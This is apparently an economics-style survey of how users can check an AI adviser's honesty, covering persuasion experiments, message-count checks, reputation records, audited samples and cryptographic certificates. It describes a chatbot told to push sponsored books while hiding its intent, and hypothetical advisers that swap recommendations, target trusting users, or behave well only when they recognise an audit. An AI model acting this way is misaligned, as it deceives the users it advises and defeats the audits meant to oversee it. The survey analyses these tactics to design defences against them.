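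In a third condition of the shopping experiments, the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books and hide its intent. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7 percent, because the chatbot used its persuasive techniques less. Participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books also fell, from 17.9 percent with ordinary promotion to 9.5 percent, on a score that gives zero to anyone who noticed no bias. Accuracy was 35.1 percent with the warning and labels.

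Learning about the promotion afterwards changed few decisions. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and they made this choice again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, including the one with the warning and labels. This suggests that people learned something from the later explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

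According to *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026), Farmer and Harding (2026) found that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products an AI recommends, relative to human recommendations. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants rate an AI's advice, learn about its hidden incentive and then rate the same advice again. This design can test whether people revise their trust after learning about the incentive, but someone who knew about it from the start might have asked different questions during the conversation.

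### Telling people the adviser's reasons

An adviser can give reasons for a recommendation without revealing its motive. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) varies the reasons but not the motive. Participants divide pension savings among several products, see a portfolio recommended by an AI model, and can then revise their own. Some see only the recommended weights, while others also see a short written rationale. Separately, the experiment varies whether participants see a riskier portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one from GPT-4o.

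This design can show whether a rationale makes people follow advice more closely, and whether that effect depends on the advice. It can't show whether disclosing reasons protects people from a biased adviser, because the two recommendations differ in risk, not in whose interests they serve. A rationale can also leave out what influenced the model's recommendation. If people follow advice more closely when it comes with a rationale, that could be because they understand the advice better or just find it more persuasive.

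### The comparison that is missing

No experiment up to October 2026 appears to have given two groups the same messages from the same AI adviser and shown its reporting rule to only one of them. Quoting a chatbot's instructions to people comes close to showing them the rule. But people can't tell from an instruction to argue for a policy how the chatbot's arguments would have differed if the policy were bad, and they would need to know this to use Bayes' formula.

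In one condition of *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants receive one numerical recommendation from a company's AI and another from a personal AI. They don't know that the company's recommendation is set exactly as far from the correct answer as the personal one, but on the opposite side. A participant who knew this could average the two numbers to get the exact answer (own arithmetic). Because participants never learn the rule, the experiment can't show how much knowing it would help them.

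The running example could supply the missing test, but the choice of rule would matter. Under the 3/7 rule, people who know the rule would make the same choices as people who simply trust every recommendation, even though the first group believes "act" leaves an even chance and the second believes it is proof. If the adviser always said "act", only the trusting group should act. Researchers would also need to ask participants for their beliefs, which should average 0.3 in the informed group. Any departure from that average in the other group would show how wrong its conjecture about the rule was (own arithmetic).

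## An adviser judged by its record or checked by a third party

Unlike some participants in these experiments, few users of an AI adviser will see its reporting rule. Someone might still be able to tell them how often it recommends action, how its past recommendations turned out, or whether a particular message came from the rule its developer announced. Each of these checks gives users part of what they would learn from reading the rule, but an AI adviser could get around any of them.

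### Counting the messages

The weakest check only counts messages. In the running example, the developer might announce the 3/7 rule and let the human confirm that the adviser sends "act" in 60 percent of cases and "decline" in the other 40 percent. She can't see which cases got which message. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, study such an adviser and compare it to universities, many of which publish how many students get each grade but not how they assign the grades.

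If the adviser said "act" every time, the count would show it and the human could ignore the advice. But the adviser can still swap messages between cases. It can say "decline" about a good proposal and "act" about a bad one that should have got "decline", and the count stays the same. Lin and Liu call a rule *credible* if no such swap would pay the adviser, given how the human responds to each message. (This is a different idea from the credibility χ of an adviser that sometimes breaks its rule.)

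With two states and two actions, the 3/7 rule is credible if

payoff(good, act) + payoff(bad, decline) ≥ payoff(good, decline) + payoff(bad, act)

where each term is what the adviser gets when the human takes that action in that state. In the running example, both sides equal 1. The adviser gains nothing from a swap, so it has no reason to depart from the rule, and the human still acts 60 percent of the time.

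With more states and actions, a swap can involve a longer cycle, in which each case gets the next one's message and the last gets the first's. Lin and Liu prove that a rule is credible exactly when no such cycle raises the adviser's total payoff, a condition called *cyclical monotonicity*. An adviser that cares only about what the human does always meets this condition, because a cycle changes which cases lead to action but not how many do. Such an adviser can therefore get its full commitment payoff by publishing only its mix of messages, whereas in the running example it would get nothing if its rule were completely hidden.

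### When a swap pays

This result is fragile because the adviser in the running example is indifferent to swapping. If it earned slightly more commission on bad proposals, it would swap as many cases as it could. Out of 100 cases, it would say "decline" in all 30 good ones and "act" in 60 of the 70 bad ones, which keeps the totals at 60 "act" and 40 "decline". A human who kept following the advice would lose 0.6 per decision, more than if the adviser always said "act" (own arithmetic).

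Lin and Liu compare two advisers, a school that recommends students to an employer and a dealer who rates used cars for a buyer. In both cases, 30 percent of the students or cars are good and the 3/7 rule is the best public rule. The school gets 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. The dealer gets 2 for any sale, but an unsold good car is still worth 1 to him.

| Adviser | Payoffs under the rule | Payoffs after a swap | Is the rule credible? |
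|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes, by a tie |
| School | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Car dealer | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | No |

*School and dealer payoffs from Lin and Liu.*

The school keeps to its rule because both it and the employer want able students to be placed. Lin and Liu prove that if the human has two actions, and acting is worth more to both sides in better states, the adviser does no worse when the human can check only a count. With more than two actions, shared interests may not guarantee this. In one of their examples with four actions, the best public rule needs two messages that each mix good and bad cases, and the adviser would gain by swapping cases between them.

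The dealer can't sell any cars. For a rating to lead to sales, at least half the cars with it must be good. Only 30 percent of all his cars are good, so some other rating would cover mostly bad cars, and nobody would buy those. He would then swap good cars that were about to sell for bad ones that weren't.

The same problem arises when competing buyers set the price, as in George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Suppose half of a dealer's cars are good. A good car is worth $6,000 to him and $8,000 to buyers, while a bad one is worth nothing to him and $2,000 to buyers. Without information, buyers would pay at most $5,000 for a car, so he keeps the good cars and sells the bad ones for $2,000. Counting the cars he keeps, he averages $4,000 per car. Honest labels would raise this to $5,000, because every car would sell for what it is worth to buyers. But if buyers trusted the labels, he could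 reverse them, sell the bad cars for $8,000 and keep the good ones, for an average of $7,000 (own arithmetic). Half the cars would still be labelled "good", so the label frequencies would not reveal the reversal. Lin and Liu prove that in such a market, if buyers can check only how often each label is used, no labelling policy earns the seller more than silence. An AI adviser that recommended assets from its owner's portfolio could have the same incentive to mislead, since the owner would rather keep the good ones.

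The count also has to cover many cases. Suppose the adviser must say "act" exactly six times in every ten decisions. Occasionally more than six of the ten proposals are good, and the adviser must reject some good ones. This lowers the human's belief after "act" to 0.498, so she never acts. With a quota of five, her belief is 0.59 and she acts half the time. Over 100 decisions, the best quota is 59 (own arithmetic).

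A chat assistant could also keep its overall count of "act" recommendations correct while treating users differently. If half its users trust it and the rest ignore it, it can say "act" every time to the trusting half and 20 percent of the time to the others. The overall rate is still 60 percent, but the trusting users lose 0.4 per decision (own arithmetic). An adviser that writes free text can also recommend some proposals more warmly than others without changing the count.

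### A public record of accuracy

People who act on advice often find out whether it was good, and they can tell others. This gives an adviser that wants to be believed in the future a reason not to lie. Best and Quigley (2024), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask how much persuasion is possible when this incentive is the only constraint on the adviser. In their model, the adviser gives advice indefinitely, while each human makes one decision and cares only about that decision.

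Suppose that everyone can see the adviser's full history and that reviews are always right. To follow the 3/7 rule, the adviser must be willing to say either "act" or "decline" in the bad state. Saying "act" wins it one action now, so it must also lose one action later, or it would say "act" every time. People can impose this loss by ignoring the adviser after each false recommendation. In the running example, they would have to ignore it for about 3.3 decisions each time, which adds up to half of all decisions. The human then acts 30 percent of the time in the long run, the same as with an honest adviser that nobody ever has to ignore (own arithmetic, for a very patient adviser).

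Best and Quigley prove in their 2017 working paper that, apart from borderline cases, a patient adviser can get its commitment payoff from a full public record only if reviews are never wrong and the best public rule does not involve chance. The 3/7 rule fails the second condition. If reviews are sometimes wrong, even an honest adviser does worse, because people have to react to unfair reviews as well as fair ones. If one review in ten is wrong, a fully honest adviser gets the human to act only 27 percent of the time (own calculation from their formula).

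They suggest a way to check a rule that involves chance. Before each decision, the seller shakes a coin in a cup and looks at it, and the customer sees the coin only after deciding. In the running example, the coin would need to land heads with probability 3/7, and the adviser could say "act" in the bad state only after heads. Everyone could check afterwards whether the rule allowed each false recommendation. If reviews are never wrong, this restores the 60 percent without anyone having to ignore the adviser.

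### Why a rough summary can work better

Unlike the coin, a less detailed record can also solve the problem of mistaken reviews. Best and Quigley describe a "review aggregator" that publishes only a good or bad rating. A good rating lasts for many reviews. If too many of them are bad, the rating becomes bad for a fixed time, and customers ignore the seller until the rating recovers. Customers don't see the individual reviews or know when the rating will next be tested.

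In the running example, the aggregator could allow 299 false recommendations in every 1,000 decisions. The adviser might use these up early by saying "act" in each of the first 430 or so decisions, and then be honest for the rest. A human who knew she was 50th in line would ignore it. But each human sees only the good rating, and she acts because about 300 of the period's 599 recommendations to act are right. The adviser therefore gets humans to act in almost 60 percent of decisions without ever losing its rating (own arithmetic, assuming reviews are never wrong). When reviews contain mistakes, these average out over a long period, so an adviser that behaves as expected rarely fails the test.

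*Persuasion for the Long Run* shows that a coarse summary of the adviser's record can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the adviser prefers to one-shot cheap talk. In the running example, this mainly benefits the adviser. With a full record, the adviser does no better under the 3/7 rule than under complete honesty, which would earn the human 0.3 per decision. The summary gives the adviser a reason to choose the 3/7 rule, which earns the human almost nothing.

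Some evidence on the effect of published summaries comes from a 2002 rule of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated American brokerages. The rule made brokerages publish the overall mix of their recommendations. According to studies that Best and Quigley cite, buy recommendations then fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and share prices began to respond more strongly to them. The rule covered only the mix of recommendations, so it is closer to the check in Lin and Liu's model than to a record of accuracy. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the rule's effect from the effects of other market changes.

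People may also draw the wrong conclusions from an adviser's record. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), buyers start out believing that the adviser follows its announced rule, but they may switch to a less trusting explanation of its advice if their purchases keep turning out badly. The paper identifies a condition under which the adviser does better in the long run by telling the full truth than by using the rule that is best for a single decision.

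*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a human who deals with the same adviser for years, as a politician does with a senior official. Her threat to punish a lie by ignoring all later advice is weak, because she would lose the advice too and both sides would gain by agreeing to start over. The paper proves that when they can renegotiate in this way, the human's payoff always stays some distance below the best she could get if her threats were firm.

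Users who judge an adviser by its record assume that its past behavior predicts its future behavior and that it cares about its reputation. A developer can replace a model and keep its name, so users may judge the new version by reviews of the old one. The developer also has little to lose from a bad reputation once it plans to withdraw the product. An assistant that could predict which users write reviews might be honest with them and say "act" to everyone else. For some advice, such as whether to change careers, nobody may ever learn whether the other choice would have been better.

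### An audited sample

In Zhang and Li's model, a trusted certifier tests the adviser before anyone relies on it. The certifier collects a sample of recommendations and pairs each one with the true state. The adviser can't influence the sample, and nobody acts on the recommendations in it. The human sees these pairs and then receives a recommendation about a new case.

With enough pairs, she learns how often each message occurs in each state. This is all she needs to work out her posterior, even though she can't read the adviser's policy.

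An observer can't always tell from the pairs why the adviser behaves as it does. Suppose its credibility is 0.8, and in the sample it says "act" in every good case and in a third of the bad ones. It might have a strict policy that allows "act" in one bad case in six, and say "act" whenever it is free to ignore the policy. Or it might have a lax policy that allows "act" in five bad cases in twelve, and tell the truth whenever it is free. An observer couldn't distinguish these two advisers from a sample of any size.

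This doesn't matter for the next decision, because the human's posterior after "act" is 0.5625 with either adviser. It would matter if the developer began to enforce the policy less. If credibility fell to 0.5, the correct posterior would drop to 0.42 with the adviser that pushes for action and rise to 0.67 with the one that prefers the truth (own arithmetic).

### The cost of a margin

Under the 3/7 rule, the human's posterior after "act" is exactly 0.5, the lowest at which she will act. A finite sample can leave her assigning a small probability to the true rule being worse. Unless she also assigns an offsetting probability to its being better, her posterior after "act" is below 0.5 and she declines.

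Zhang and Li therefore look for rules with a *margin*, under which following each recommendation is better for the human than any other action by at least some amount γ. In the running example, acting at a belief of p is better than declining by 2p − 1, so the best rule with a margin of γ gets her to act in a share

0.6 ÷ (1 + γ)

of cases. If the adviser recommends action in a third of bad cases, for example, the margin is 0.125 and she acts 53 percent of the time. The margin costs the adviser about 7 percentage points of action and earns her an average of 0.07 per decision.

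A larger margin also reduces the number of pairs the certifier has to collect.

| Chance of "act" in the bad state | Posterior after "act" | How often she acts | Her average payoff | Pairs that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 0.50 | 60% | 0 | No number |
| 2/5 | 0.52 | 58% | +0.02 | 163,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.56 | 53% | +0.07 | 11,100 |
| 1/5 | 0.68 | 44% | +0.16 | 1,400 |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | +0.30 | 270 |

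*Own arithmetic. The last column applies a formula in Zhang and Li and gives a 95 percent chance that the sample frequencies support following the advice.*

These sample sizes are conservative because the formula must work for any rule the adviser might use. A human who can narrow down the possible rules needs far fewer pairs. If she knows that the adviser says "act" in either 33 or 90 percent of bad cases, and initially considers the two rates equally likely, 50 pairs are enough (my calculation from another of their formulas).

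In some problems, requiring even a tiny margin substantially reduces the adviser's payoff. Zhang and Li show that a small margin reduces it only slightly if some rule with the same messages gives the human a strict reason to follow each one. No rule could do this for the judge who considers life imprisonment and execution equally just, so requiring a margin would rule out recommending either.

The audit also assumes that the adviser follows the same rule during the sample and afterwards. A developer breaks this assumption whenever it updates the model. Even without an update, a model that could recognise test questions might break it by saying "act" in a third of bad cases when tested by the certifier and in all bad cases when advising users. Users would then act every time and lose 0.4 per decision. The certifier could instead sample live conversations, which would leave no test to recognise.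 But people would be acting on the sampled recommendations, and the adviser could shape the sample to win trust later. Zhang and Li's results don't cover that case.

Their guarantee also requires every rule the human considers possible to use the same set of messages. Otherwise, after the audit, she might receive a message that only a worse adviser would send. A language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so an auditor would have to group its answers into a few categories, such as "recommends" and "advises against". The audit would then miss differences in wording that influenced users but fell within a single category.

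### A draw the adviser never sees

An audit shows how the adviser behaved in other cases. A stronger check would prove that the message in front of the human came from the announced rule. In *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Azar (2026) works out what such a proof requires. Azar considers a regulator that publishes the results of bank stress tests. The regulator might want a rule that involves chance, so that the published results reveal enough to discipline weak banks but not enough to start a bank run.

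Attaching a proof to each message isn't enough if the adviser sees the message before sending it. Under the 3/7 rule, the draw is "decline" in four bad cases out of seven. An adviser that sees this result could discard it and draw again, and the message it sent would still carry a valid proof. With two draws, it could say "act" in 67 percent of bad cases, and the human's correct posterior after "act" would fall to 0.39 (own arithmetic).

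Azar also worries about an adviser that discards an unfavourable draw and sends nothing. If the human knows there was a draw, they can infer from the silence that it was unfavourable, just as a buyer can infer that a car's inspection report is bad when the dealer won't show it. The tactic is more useful when silence could have an innocent explanation, such as a technical fault.

Azar's solution hides the draw from the adviser. The adviser learns the state, and a secure procedure then draws the message and delivers it, with a certificate, to the human alone. The adviser can refuse to take part once it knows the state, but everyone sees the refusal, and it can't depend on the draw. In the running example, the adviser has no reason to refuse, because refusing in the bad state would give up a 3/7 chance that the human acts. The human therefore acts 60 percent of the time. Azar's adviser doesn't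 need the fear of bad reviews to keep it to the rule, unlike the seller with the coin and cup, who sees the coin before speaking.

Two parties can run this procedure without a trusted go-between by using *secure two-party computation*, cryptographic methods that let them compute something together while each learns only its own result. Azar proves that nothing weaker would work, because any system that could deliver messages this way could also perform every other secure two-party computation.

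The proof uses a special case in which the state is a pair of random strings and the message is one of them, chosen by a coin toss. The human learns one string and which of the two it is, while the adviser knows both strings but not which one the human received. Cryptographers call this *random oblivious transfer*, and they can build all other secure two-party computation from it. Its security depends on the adviser having limited computing power, just as the security of ordinary encryption depends on an attacker having limited computing power.

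The certificate proves that the message was drawn fairly given the state entered into the procedure, but not that the state entered was true. If the adviser could enter "good" every time, the human would always receive "act" with a valid certificate, and the message would be worthless. Azar leaves this problem to auditors and bank supervisors, who can inspect a balance sheet. An AI adviser's state may be its own judgment of whether a proposal suits the user, which is much harder for an outsider to verify.

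A certificate also doesn't help the human understand the rule. For a language model, the announced rule would in practice be the model itself, including its weights and settings. Azar's theorem covers any rule that a computer can run efficiently, though the report doesn't estimate how much computation a large model would require. A certificate could show that a particular model wrote an answer, but not how often that model recommends bad proposals. An auditor could measure that on a sample, and the certificate could then confirm that the user is talking to the model the auditor tested. Together, the audit and the certificate would expose a secret update, but not a model that behaves well only when it recognises an audit, because its weights would be the same in both cases and the certificate would remain valid.
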